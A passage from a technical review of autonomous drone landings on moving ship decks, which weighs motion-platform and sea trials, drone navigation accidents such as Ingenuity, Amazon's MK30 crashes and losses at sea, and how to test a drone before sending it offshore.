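Here ω₀ sets the frequency and λ sets how quickly the oscillation dies away. Several oscillators with different frequencies approximate an irregular sea, and a model of the boat's mass, damping and tendency to right itself converts them into deck motion. Running the equations forward from the latest estimate gives a forecast. A planner can search the forecast for an interval when the deck is nearly level and its tilt is changing slowly.

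In simulation, the boat's estimated position was typically off by 0.12 m and its estimated orientation by 1 degree. In forecasts of up to two seconds, those errors rose to 0.74 m and 11 degrees. Novák and colleagues consider the forecasts accurate enough for planning. However, *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters* (Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) points out that MPC-NE, an earlier landing method, lands only when the deck tilts less than 5 degrees. A forecast that is off by 11 degrees could easily miss such a moment or predict one that never comes. Frequent replanning helps, because a forecast for the last half second before landing should be better than one for two seconds.

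During descent, Novák and colleagues' planner controls the drone's vertical speed relative to the boat. If a wave lifts the boat, the drone slows its descent or climbs.

The drone also needs a rule for giving up. Shankar and colleagues calculate how much clearance it needs to slow to an acceptable touchdown speed of 0.3 m/s:

stopping distance = (closing speed² − 0.3²) ÷ (2 × 0.7)

The 0.7 is a cautious limit, in m/s², on how hard the drone can brake relative to the deck. A drone closing at 0.8 m/s needs 39 cm to brake. If, on three consecutive checks 0.05 seconds apart, the drone has too little distance or is braking too weakly, it climbs back to its hover height, waits four seconds and tries again.

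An ordinary autopilot stops the motors after touchdown only once the aircraft stops moving, which never happens on a heaving deck. The drone that Shankar and colleagues built therefore cuts its motors when it comes within 7 cm of the deck, and drops. A drone closing at 0.29 m/s would speed up to about 1.2 m/s in a 7 cm free fall, so its legs have to absorb a landing much faster than its approach.

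### Modelling the deck or reacting to its image

With an explicit deck model, an engineer can check the forecasts against how the deck moved. The boat also sends its own sensor data, so the drone can follow it even when the cameras have lost sight of it. This approach requires equipment on the boat, a working radio link, and a wave model that fits the sea conditions.

Angelis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that reacts directly to the camera image. Software picks out up to 25 distinctive points on the landing pad in the current and previous images. The pad can carry any sufficiently detailed pattern. A neural network receives these points, along with the drone's speed, orientation and rate of turn, and returns a tilt and a thrust. It does not receive the deck's position or a forecast. The drone still gets its speed partly from satellite positioning, so the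 method as tested does not solve landing under jamming.

The two approaches are more similar than this suggests, because the data that reached the controller's final layers contained an implicit estimate of the deck's motion. Angelis and colleagues showed this by training another small network to recover the motion from those data. It recovered the deck's relative speed with a typical error of 0.12 m/s. Tilt was harder to recover, with an average error of about 7 degrees.

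The controller of Shankar and colleagues also makes no explicit forecast in flight, but it has a memory of recent deck motion. The team trained it alongside a second network, which estimated how well each descent was likely to turn out. That network received the deck's height for the next six seconds, which was available because the simulator was replaying a recording. The controller never received those heights, but training favoured descents that suited them. Versions of the controller without a memory did not learn to land.

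### Landings on motion platforms

Basak, Datta and Chopra (2026), in *Vision-based Quadrotor Landing Tests on a Large Stochastic Platform under Degraded Visibility*, landed a quadrotor on a 1.5-ton Stewart platform, a plate that six adjustable legs can shift and tilt in every direction. The platform reproduced the irregular motion of a DDG-51-class destroyer. The drone found the deck using only its camera, without GPS or lidar. After flights in good visibility, the team covered parts of the deck's pattern, dimmed the light, distorted the view with water and added glare.

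The drone landed in every condition, with tracking errors of up to 14 percent of its footprint and up to 2.2 degrees in pitch and roll. The published summary describes the results as repeatable but doesn't give the number of attempts, so there could have been one landing in each condition or dozens. It also doesn't mention wind.

*Refinement and Characterization of Feature-Based Vision Algorithm for Ship-Deck Landing* (Britcher, Datta and Chopra, 2025) measured the accuracy of a similar vision method indoors, with a drone held by hand above a small platform that moved like a ship's deck in sea state 6. Position errors stayed below 2 cm under glare, in dim light and with about half the landing pattern covered. With ordinary helipad markings instead of a detailed pattern, the software matched 40 points per image rather than 369, and the pitch error rose from 1.6 to 5.0 degrees.

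In most of these tests, the camera was only 40 cm above the pad. At 85 cm, the number of matched points fell from about 346 to 44, so a ship would need a larger pattern to guide a drone from several metres up. When a pilot hovered the drone over a stationary pad in dim light, with half the pattern covered, some tilt readings were wrong by more than 10 degrees. Britcher and colleagues note that such an error could make a drone reject a calm interval, which would delay the landing but not cause a crash.

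Shankar and colleagues landed a 3.2 kg quadcopter 51 times on a platform that replayed a ship's recorded heave, scaled down to 0.70 m. Fixed cameras in the room tracked the drone for 31 landings, and it relied on its own camera for the other 20. It landed every time, but on the first attempt in only 77 percent of the flights with room cameras and 50 percent of the others. In all but one landing in each group, it was approaching the platform at less than 0.5 m/s when the motors stopped.

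Twenty successful landings are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, by the same calculation as for the river flights. Retries also take time and battery charge. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, one landing in 32 would need more than five attempts.

The platform moved only up and down, and not very far. A heave of 3.5 m with the same 7.5-second period would reach a vertical speed of about 1.5 m/s. The controller can command a climb of at most 1 m/s, so the deck could hit a drone that was trying to abort its landing. The developers would have to raise that limit, and probably retrain the controller, before using it on a ship in heavy seas.

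Angelis and colleagues ran the largest set of platform trials, with 358 landings. Their platform rolled up to 20 degrees to either side and heaved with an amplitude of 0.25 m, completing a cycle every five seconds. A landing counted as a full success if the drone matched the platform's tilt to within 10 degrees and its speed to within 1.5 m/s. Of the 358 landings, 209 (58 percent) met both criteria.

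The team also reports a "general success" rate of 97 percent, which includes drones that landed at too steep an angle but stayed on the platform. An offshore operator can't assume the higher figure would apply, because a drone that stays on a dry test pad after a steep landing could slide off wet steel.

### A pool and a boat rocked by hand

The same controller then made 53 landings on a pad floating in a pool, where people made waves by hand. It fully succeeded in 48, or 91 percent, and only one landing failed by the looser standard. The pad moved irregularly, whereas the training had used regular sine waves, so this is good evidence that the controller can handle a new pattern of motion. But the waves were small, moving the pad only 13 cm between its highest and lowest points.

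Angelis and colleagues tested "very rough" conditions only in simulation, with a deck that heaved up to 5 m and tilted up to 30 degrees. In tests of 500 landings, the type of controller they used in the pool succeeded 63 percent of the time. A version that used a known marker on the deck succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for MPC-NE. These results are useful for comparing methods, but a success rate of 63 to 74 percent would be too low for an operator with one drone and one deck, even if the drone did as well at sea.

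Novák and colleagues also simulated the large waves in their paper's title. In simulation, their method estimated the boat's position nearly three times as accurately as an earlier method that did not model waves. Outdoors, they rocked the boat by hand while the drone followed it. In a landing test, another boat towed the landing boat, and the drone completed its final manoeuvre within six seconds. They report that the drone landed repeatedly, but give no number of attempts, success rate or wave height.

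### Flights from a ship in Chesapeake Bay

Gamagedara and colleagues flew a drone from two US Naval Academy vessels in Chesapeake Bay, a large inlet on the American east coast, in mild winds and under clear or overcast skies. They measured the drone's position relative to the ship in two ways. The first was real-time kinematic GPS, in which a second receiver on the ship sends corrections to the drone and reduces the error to centimetres. The second was visual-inertial odometry with the camera facing the ship, which treated the ship as the stationary background. This works as long as the ship does not speed up, slow down or turn sharply.

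During the satellite-guided test, the ship moved at about 5 knots in a crosswind of about 6 knots. A person handled the take-off and steered the drone by keyboard to about 5 m behind the stern. The drone then flew by itself to a point above the deck and descended at 0.2 m/s. Its average distance from the planned path during the landing was 14 cm, and it touched down about 3 cm from the target. With vision, the average distance from the path was 12 cm. The paper gives three different figures for the final error with vision, ranging from under 10 cm to about 17 cm.

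Gamagedara and colleagues describe the vision flights as the first autonomous, vision-based launch and recovery of a multirotor drone at sea. They made several flights but report detailed results for only one of each type, and they give no success rate or wave height. The drone descended at a constant speed without predicting the deck's motion, which was enough on a ship that moved gently.

Most of the difficulties had other causes. The ship's rear wall was so plain that the visual estimate drifted when the camera was close to it, so the team had to put up two posters. The camera's weight brought the six-rotor drone close to its maximum thrust in the airwake, so the team switched to an eight-rotor one. The measured heading was sometimes noticeably wrong, perhaps because of the ship's steel or its radio equipment. Vision failed when the camera pointed at the sun, and the team warns that clouds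 and wakes can produce false features.

### Official and company reports

On 14 October 2026, the US Navy announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a moving ship at sea without GPS or a pilot. The drone recognises the ship by its shape and other visual cues, and its software predicts the deck's movement, according to Eurasia Review's reprint of the announcement, *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*. If this works reliably, a ship would not need a special marker or the costly radar that has guided other drones to a deck.

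The US Navy says a drone landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot, but there is no published trial count, success rate or sea state. The Navy did not name the aircraft, the ship or the date of the test, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot*. Engineers had first flown a small drone indoors over a scale model of a patrol craft. TechRadar's *US Navy flies pilotless drone onto pitching ship in GPS-jammed test* reports jamming in its headline, but the announcement does not specify whether anyone jammed the signals or the drone simply did not use them. The Navy describes the software as ready for operational testing, so its performance in regular use is still unknown.

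In an earlier Navy test off California, a 25 kg quadcopter took off from a ship and landed on it, both while the ship was stationary and while it was moving. Defense-Aerospace reports that one researcher stood by with a joystick in case the drone lost its navigation, but it doesn't give a success rate either.

The evidence for the British trial is thinner. Udinmwen (2026), in *A crewless British boat just proved it can send drones*, reports that the Royal Navy tested Pioneer, a crewless boat that launched a drone in rough seas. One version of the headline mentions 14-foot (4.3 m) waves, but as conditions the boat can handle, which may not be those during the trial. There is no published count of launches or recoveries. The drone was also on a cable, so a successful recovery would be weak evidence that a free-flying drone could find the deck by itself.

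Near Earth Autonomy, an American company, planned a September 2026 demonstration for the US Navy, with night operations and flights between moving vessels, according to AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy Wins U.S. Navy Contract for Maritime Drone Operations*. This was a company plan, so it is not yet evidence of performance.

| Trial | What moved the deck | Attempts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Platform with destroyer motion | No count published | Landed in every visual condition |
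| Shankar and colleagues | Platform with 0.70 m heave | 51 | 100% landed, some after retries |
| Angelis and colleagues | Platform with roll and heave | 358 | 58% full success, 97% general success |
| Angelis and colleagues | Small waves in a pool | 53 | 91% full success, 98% general success |
| Novák and colleagues | People rocking a boat, or another boat towing it | No count published | Repeated landings |
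| Gamagedara and colleagues | Ship under way in mild wind | No count published | Landed within about 3 cm with GPS and 17 cm or less with vision |
| US Navy, 2026 (official claim) | Ship at sea | No count published | Landed without GPS |
| British trial, 2026 (press report) | Crewless boat in rough seas | No count published | Launched a cabled drone |

### How well a motion platform predicts results at sea

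There seems to be no published trial in which the same drone and controller landed many times on both a motion platform and a ship in open water. Angelis and colleagues come closest. Their controller did better on a floating pad in a pool than on a motion platform, probably because the platform tilted through a range of 40 degrees and the pad through only 25. A platform can therefore be a harder test than mild real waves. This makes it useful early in acceptance testing, because a controller that can't land on a platform is unlikely to land on a ship that moves the same way.

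Landing successfully on a motion platform is weaker evidence than landing on a ship at sea. The platform stays in one place, so the drone does not have to follow it through an airwake. There is also no hull to disturb the compass, no low sun over the water and no salt on the lens. Large heave is hard to reproduce because the platform would need several metres of vertical travel. Researchers can scale the motion down, as Shankar and colleagues did, but this also reduces the deck's speed and makes the landing easier to time.

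The Chesapeake flights had the opposite limitation. They included real wind, light and steel, but the deck moved too gently to test a controller's timing. Rough seas usually bring strong wind and violent deck motion together, and neither test combined them, so good results on the platform and in calm water don't show that a drone is ready for rough seas.

Researchers could measure the effect of conditions that a motion platform doesn't reproduce by recording a ship's deck motion during real landings, replaying it on the platform at full scale and repeating the landings with the same drone. If the drone landed successfully in 95 of 100 attempts on the platform and 80 of 100 at sea, the 15-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of wind, light and the ship itself. With only 20 attempts in each place, the same success rates would mean 19 landings on the platform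 and 16 at sea, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

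## Accidents and the record of deployed systems

Accident reports cover some of the conditions that trials leave out, but a drone that comes down in the sea may have failed for an unrelated reason, so the reports need to be sorted by cause. The clearest documented case of a drone's navigation failing over unfamiliar ground occurred on Mars.

### Ingenuity over sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter was the first aircraft to fly on another planet. Its engineers planned up to five test flights in 30 days. It made 72 over almost three years and flew more than 30 times as far as planned, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

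Radio signals from Earth take at least five minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer the Ingenuity helicopter. Mars has no navigation satellites, and a compass is of little use there. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes a Kalman filter that combined earlier measurements from an inertial measurement unit, an altimeter and a downward camera to update its estimate of the helicopter's state. Only the camera could limit sideways drift, because the altimeter measured only height.

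The engineers designed the camera system for pebbly, flat ground. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) confirms that the navigation software assumed a flat surface. These choices were reasonable for five flights, although smooth sand was already a known hazard. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes Martian dunes with so little texture that a rover's visual odometry sometimes failed completely. A rover can stop and turn its cameras towards rockier ground, but a small helicopter has to land within minutes on whatever is below it.

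By December 2023, Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater covered in steep, smooth sand ripples.

| Flight | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 22 December 2023 | Crossed its widest stretch of nearly featureless sand |
| 71 | 6 January 2024 | Emergency landing at about 2.5 m/s sideways, with no apparent damage |
| 72 | 18 January 2024 | Hard landing that broke the rotor blades |

*Ingenuity*'s hard landings probably began with flight 71, which The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The little helicopter that could’* dates to 6 January. At the investigators' briefing, which SpaceNews reported, chief engineer Travis Brown said that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on flight 70 but stayed within the range of past experience. He placed the emergency landing on flight 71. The caption to NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* links the smooth terrain to a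 rough landing and could be read as referring to flight 70, but the briefing is more specific.

The helicopter landed on that flight at five times the sideways speed its engineers had designed for, and so with 25 times the sideways kinetic energy. Controllers then planned flight 72 as a short vertical hop to check the aircraft and find out where it was. It climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could not find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

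The investigators consider the following sequence most likely:

1. With too few features to track, the helicopter misjudged its velocity and came down with a high sideways speed.
2. It hit the slope of a sand ripple hard, then pitched and rolled.
3. The sudden rotation bent the spinning blades beyond their design limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip.
4. The damaged rotor vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root.
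5. The motors drew too much power, and the radio link failed.

The sideways speed of 2.5 m/s was five times the design value of about 0.5 m/s. If the IMU alone had guided the descent, a constant acceleration error of 0.04 m/s² would have produced a speed error of about 0.5 m/s in 12 seconds. On Mars, where gravity is 3.7 m/s², a tilt estimate that is wrong by about 0.6 degrees causes an acceleration error of that size.

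Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data and that investigators had no black box or eyewitnesses. Metal fatigue or hidden damage from flight 71 could have broken the blades just before touchdown rather than just after. The team first suspected that the blades had struck the sand, but later changed its mind. The loss of trackable features is better supported than the later steps because it appears in the flight data, while the order in which the blades failed was inferred from photographs and structural analysis. Grip also described the root cause as bland terrain "possibly in combination with high local slopes", so the lack of texture may not have been the only problem.

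Seventy flights without losing the helicopter would have put the upper bound on its loss rate at about 4 percent per flight, by the rule of three. That bound was almost no use for estimating the risk of flying over a field of sand ripples.

### How sand compares with water

Smooth sand is most like calm water under an even sky. Over both, the camera detects few distinct points, and the speed estimate soon depends on the IMU. Sand ripples are shaped like a swell, so they disturb the height reading in a similar way.

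The main difference between sand and waves is that sand stays still, so any pebble that Ingenuity found gave a true speed. Ingenuity's failure was therefore easier to detect, since the software can count the features it is tracking and respond when there are too few. Over a choppy sea, that count would be high enough even though the waves' movement made the speed estimate wrong.

Sand also reflects a laser well, so Ingenuity's altimeter had a usable surface. Sand can support a wreck too, and the helicopter's battery, sensors and computer survived and went on recording the weather, whereas a drone that loses its way over the sea usually sinks. But a drone on Earth normally has satellite positioning, which would have prevented most of Ingenuity's difficulty. For the example drone, the accident is therefore strong evidence about flight over a featureless surface after the satellite signal has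 failed, but weak evidence about ordinary flights with a good signal.

The investigators recommended navigation that works better over terrain with few visual features. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* addresses a related weakness by dropping the assumption of flat ground, so that a future helicopter could fly near cliffs and craters, though its camera would still need visual features to track.

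### The Amazon crashes in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that the first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad. It then cut power to all six propellers at a height of 66 m. The second drone cut power to all of its propellers at about 56 m.

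The drones crashed after their software registered them as already on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. All the accounts include the update and the false altitude, but they differ on the weather.

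Bloomberg described a light rain and reported, citing NTSB documents, that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar sensors. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The copied record lists "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), meaning visibility and distance from cloud were good enough to fly by sight. Light rain can fall in such conditions, so the entry supports neither account. The probable cause doesn't mention rain, but an investigator could leave out a contributing condition.

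The rain version may look better supported than it is because other outlets repeated it. DroneDJ (2025) attributes its account to Bloomberg. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, repeats the story and calls the incident an AI malfunction. Neither source adds an independent weather observation. A light shower over a test range could also go unrecorded at a weather station some distance away, in which case both versions would be partly right.

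Whether it rained affects what an offshore operator can learn from the crashes. If it did, they are a case of environment shift, because a new lidar setting worked in dry air and failed in wet air, and sea spray could have a similar effect. If it was dry, they are an ordinary software fault that could have happened anywhere. Either way, Amazon's flights before the update were poor evidence of how the drone would behave after it.

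The reported mechanism is physically plausible. A lidar pulse takes about 440 billionths of a second to return from the ground 66 m below, and about 3 billionths to return from a water drop half a metre away. A drop reflects little light, and a sensor normally ignores such weak echoes. DroneDJ reports that the update increased the lidar's sensitivity, which would make the software more likely to accept them. Dark water also returns a weak echo, so an engineer preparing a drone for the sea could easily make the same change. A setting sensitive enough to detect the water may also detect spray.

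A landing sensor separate from the lidar might have prevented the crashes. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it landed. Its software registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Under that rule, a false lidar reading would not have been enough on its own. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. The company called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the older system would have prevented an accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause a crash.

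The choice is harder for a drone that lands on ships, because on a moving deck the software may have to stop the motors at a set height, as it did in the trials by Shankar and colleagues. A drone that follows this rule needs a second sensor to confirm the height, since a false reading could stop the motors far above the deck.

### Dust and a crane in Arizona

Amazon paused its drone service in January 2025 but said the Oregon crashes were not the main reason. According to FLYING, the company wanted to address a concern, which arose after flights in the Arizona desert, that dust could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors. Amazon said wrong altitude data would occur only in "extremely rare cases". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March, and commercial flights resumed in April.

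The dust problem is a better example of environment shift than the crashes, because Amazon itself connected it to a new place. It is also more encouraging, because Amazon says it recognised and corrected the hazard during operations, and neither FLYING nor Claims Journal attributes a crash to dust. An offshore operator could look for the same warning signs in altitude logs from early flights near spray.

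In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. According to FLYING's summary of the NTSB's preliminary reports, the planned flight altitude was about 60 m, and the crane's boom could reach about 90 m. The crane operator estimated that the drones struck it at roughly 46 to 50 m. The preliminary reports do not establish why the drones failed to avoid it. Service vessels bring similar moving, temporary obstacles to offshore wind farms, so a route that was clear one week may be blocked the next.

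In both Oregon and Arizona, the second drone crashed before anyone had stopped the fleet. Drones that share software, settings and routes can also share a failure. If each of two drones had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a given flight, both would crash once in a million pairs of flights. A common fault makes the second crash almost as likely as the first. An operator with five identical drones offshore therefore has less backup than it would if the drones failed independently.

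### Four losses at sea

The losses over water can be sorted by whether the same fault would have occurred over a field and whether the aircraft would have survived it there.

The most thoroughly explained case is the loss of a six-rotor delivery drone near Sentosa Island, Singapore, on 19 February 2024. *UAV, near Sentosa Island, Singapore, 2024* summarises the official investigation. The drone, a DrN-355LS made by ST Engineering Aerospace and operated by Skyports Delivery, was on its sixth flight, following a planned route about 50 m above the sea and beyond its pilot's sight.

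The drone carried two satellite receivers that each sent a position to the flight computer five times a second. Eight minutes after take-off, the second receiver sent a latitude of about 130 degrees, though the maximum is 90. The computer calculated a difference of 9,999.99 m between the two positions. That number was presumably a limit in the software, because latitudes that far apart would be separated by thousands of kilometres.

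The bad latitude lasted only a moment, but the software calculated a difference of more than 20 m for over five seconds, long enough to trigger an error. Averaging could produce this effect. If the software averaged the difference over the previous six seconds, or 30 readings, a single reading of 9,999.99 m would keep the average above 300 m for six seconds, even if the other 29 readings were zero.

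After the error message, the drone hovered for five seconds to let the pilot take over, then began an automatic landing straight down. The pilot could have stopped the descent by selecting a manual hover mode. He had seen this error only once before, during a check on the ground, and he told investigators that it startled him. By the time he remembered the right command, the drone was on the water and sinking.

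The investigators thought that outside interference probably disturbed the receiver, but they could not determine how it produced an impossible latitude. They found that the software never checked that the latitude was valid. The ground station displayed the error but not how to respond to it, and the operator's quick-reference guide was on a separate laptop. "Pilot error" would therefore be a poor description of the accident. The manufacturer added the missing check and changed how the software handles large differences between receivers, and the operator retrained its pilots.

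Over a field, the same latitude would have caused the same error and descent, but the drone might have landed intact. The automatic landing turned a brief data fault into a total loss. The example drone would face the same danger if its operator kept its fallback settings for cities.

A fault is harder to classify when nobody can reproduce it. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2017) reported that a Falcon 8 drone took off from a ship in the North Sea on 17 April 2017 for an inspection. It passed its hover checks about 20 m from the ship and held its position by GPS. At about 30 m, it appeared to enter an emergency return mode, which indicated that it had lost its control link. The pilot tried two other modes but could not regain control, and the drone descended into the sea.

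The crew recovered the drone, and the manufacturer tested the aircraft, its software and the ground station without finding a fault. The ship's radio equipment or steel structure could have disturbed the link, or there could have been an intermittent electronic fault that did not recur during testing. No published evidence favours either explanation, so the cause remains unknown, and the ship's proximity alone is not enough to count the case as an example of interference.

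A raised edge on a ship contributed to the loss of a Schiebel Camcopter S-100 on 18 October 2016. AAIB (2017) reports that the uncrewed helicopter lifted off from the ship's helideck near the Outer Hebrides, in Scotland, and immediately pitched up and moved backwards. It was too low to clear the edge, which was 19 cm high and about 2 m behind it. The impact damaged the tail, the tail rotor stopped working, and the aircraft spiralled into the sea.

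The manufacturer later changed the software to reduce the operator's workload during take-off, which suggests that workload contributed but does not establish why the aircraft moved backwards. Over a level field, the same movement might have ended with a correction and a second attempt. Deck trials concentrate on landing, but take-off also leaves little room for error.

In the fourth case, which is the simplest to explain, the engine of a Tekever AR3 fixed-wing drone stopped over the English Channel on 2 July 2022. AAIB (2023) traces the failure to a low-pressure fuel pump that broke and tripped its fuse. The same fuse supplied the high-pressure pump, so both pumps stopped and the engine stopped receiving fuel. The drone parachuted into the sea, and its operator recovered it.

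The AR3's wiring would have had the same weakness over land. Its two pumps shared one fuse, so a single failure could disable both, just as it could with two estimators that share one flow sensor. The operator stopped flying the type until improvements were in place.

### Sorting the accidents by cause

| Accident | Best-supported cause | Part played by the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity, 2024 | Too little surface texture (most likely) | Main cause |
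| Amazon MK30s, Oregon, 2024 | Software update and false altitude | Accounts of rain conflict |
| Delivery drone, Sentosa, 2024 | Missing software check and late pilot response | Probable radio interference; water made the landing a loss |
| Falcon 8, North Sea, 2017 | Unknown, after an apparent loss of data link | Unknown |
| Camcopter, Outer Hebrides, 2016 | Backward movement at take-off, perhaps with high workload | Raised deck edge close behind |
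| Tekever AR3, English Channel, 2022 | Fuel pump failure and a shared fuse | No known part in the engine failure |

None of the four losses at sea has been traced to waves, glint or any other property of the water that might mislead a sensor. The closest case is the Thames crash, in which CHIRP's reviewers suspected conflicting height readings.

This does not mean that such errors are rare, since a good satellite fix can hide them. If a drone loses the signal and sinks, the camera images and sensor logs that could explain the loss may sink with it. The Sentosa investigators could reconstruct events because the ground station had recorded the flight data. The few accidents covered here were also chosen because investigators published something about them, so they are not a random sample of drone losses.

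The sea can contribute to an accident without causing the original fault. Water made a safe automatic landing impossible at Sentosa, and a ship's deck left the Camcopter no room to recover. An operator who fixed every known weakness in a drone's sensors could still lose the drone because of a fallback rule or a crowded deck.

### Crewless boats in US Navy tests

Crewless boats provide more evidence that failures at sea can have causes other than the sea. During a US Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, one autonomous boat stalled. While officials were working on a software fault, another boat struck the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the boats, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World.

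Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention. Only the first of the two incidents was a collision, though both are sometimes described as collisions.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two other people. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

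If the account is right, these were mainly integration failures, in which parts that may work separately do not work together. Reuters does not report that waves, glare or spray contributed, and the same failures could have happened on a calm lake, so the incidents are not evidence of environment shift. They are relevant to the example drone because moving offshore often also adds new equipment, such as a ship's base station or another company's landing software. A commander also needs a dependable way to stop every vehicle when one fails.

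### Eight days offshore

Reports of success need the same scrutiny. The American manufacturer MARTAC announced that its T38 Devil Ray had completed an eight-day autonomous mission off California. The 38-foot (11.6 m) crewless boat is owned by a US Navy test range. According to MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore*, no escort boats took part. The sea averaged state 3 and at times reached state 5, with waves up to 10 feet (3 m) high.

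The boat averaged just over 4 knots, or about 800 nautical miles in eight days. It spent two of those days roughly 400 nautical miles from shore, running on one engine at a time to save fuel while holding its assigned position. MARTAC also says the boat avoided several fixed and moving objects and followed the international rules for preventing collisions.

This is useful evidence that a crewless boat can operate for days in moderately rough water, well beyond the sheltered rivers and coasts of most navigation tests. But it is only one mission, described by the company that built the boat. A single success is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent per mission, and companies have little reason to announce failed missions. The announcement omits the number of remote interventions and how the boat found its position, so it can't be used to judge how the boat would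 perform without satellites.

The result also transfers poorly to aircraft. If a boat's position estimate becomes unreliable, it can slow down, float and wait for a better signal. It can also run on one engine for two days. A four-rotor drone has perhaps half an hour of battery power, and if one motor stops, it may be unable to hold its position.

### Loss rates over land and sea

Operators would most like to know how much more often drones are lost at sea than over land. This cannot be calculated from the accidents described here, because a rate requires a count of flights or flight hours as well as losses. FLYING reports that the drone-delivery companies Zipline and Wing have together completed more than 2 million deliveries, but without matching figures for their losses and for similar aircraft at sea, that total cannot be used to compare the two environments.

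Counting crashes by location would be misleading because it ignores their causes. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, an MQ-9A Reaper descended from its assigned altitude and hit the Mediterranean in December 2024. A count by location would record both this crash and the Tekever's fuel-pump failure as losses at sea. Test losses also need a separate count. Amazon says it designs trials at its closed range to push its drones to their limits, so crashes there may not indicate how often a customer's delivery would fail.

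Even with accurate flight hours, loss rates over land and sea aren't comparable if operators define a loss differently in each place. The rates can also differ when the drone is equally reliable in both. In an invented example, a drone makes five forced landings per 1,000 flight hours over both land and sea. Operators write off one in five of the drones that come down on land and four in five of those that come down in water. The loss rate is then one per 1,000 hours over land and four per 1,000 over the sea. This difference would justify floats or a recovery boat, but not a redesign of the navigation.

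A fair comparison would therefore count forced landings and navigation faults as well as wrecks, for the same type of drone running the same software. It would also need many flight hours. If the true loss rate at sea were four drones per 1,000 hours, an operator would still have about a 45 percent chance of flying 200 hours without losing one, and could easily conclude that flying over the sea made no difference.

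## Testing a drone before it is sent to sea

Before sending a drone to sea, an operator can test for particular faults, starting at a desk and ending at the offshore site. This is a faster way to find out what is wrong than counting losses. No developer seems to have published a full programme for moving a drone from land to open water, including its pass marks and failures, so the example drone is used here to show what one might look like. Its limits and costs are invented, but the hazards come from physics, trials and accident reports.

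### Setting a pass criterion for each assumption

The operator's engineer first lists what the drone relies on over the city and marks each item that changes at sea. For each marked item, she sets a testable limit based on the job. Suppose the drone inspects turbines from 40 m away, its pilot needs up to a minute to notice a navigation fault and steer clear, and the operator wants a margin of 10 m. The drone may then drift no more than 30 m in that minute. If its flow sensor follows ripples 0.4 m apart, it drifts 47 m and fails the test.

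| Assumption over the city | Change at sea | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The surface stays still | Waves move | Drifts no more than 30 m in the first minute without satellites |
| The height sensor gets a clear return | Dark, tilting water | Stays at least 5 m above the highest crest unless landing |
| The take-off point stays put | The boat moves | Returns to within 5 m of a boat that has moved 500 m |
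| The compass is right at start-up | Steel deck | Heading within 3 degrees of a two-antenna satellite reading |
| People stand on paving in ordinary clothes | Survival suits on steel grating | Finds 95 percent of technicians at the inspection distance |
| The drone can land almost anywhere | Water below | Never starts an automatic descent into water while it can reach a deck |

Each criterion also needs a set of test conditions and a number of repeats. A drone that stays within 30 m once, over a gentle swell, may have done so by luck, and even after 30 successes in a row the true failure rate could still be 10 percent. The engineer should settle these numbers before the first test, because a team that has already paid for a boat will be tempted to loosen the limit to 35 m.

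### From recordings to the open sea

Replaying a recorded flight is the cheapest way to start testing. The operator flies a drone over the sea with a good satellite signal and records its camera images, inertial sensor readings, heights and positions. Engineers then run the navigation software on the recording with the satellite data removed, and compare the path it computes with the path recorded by satellite. They can reuse the recording for every later version of the software. But a recording can't show where a wrong position estimate would have steered the drone.

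Simulation can show that, and it also allows tests that would be too risky with a real aircraft, such as losing all satellite signals 10 m from a turbine. However, the simulated sea contains only the effects someone has modelled.

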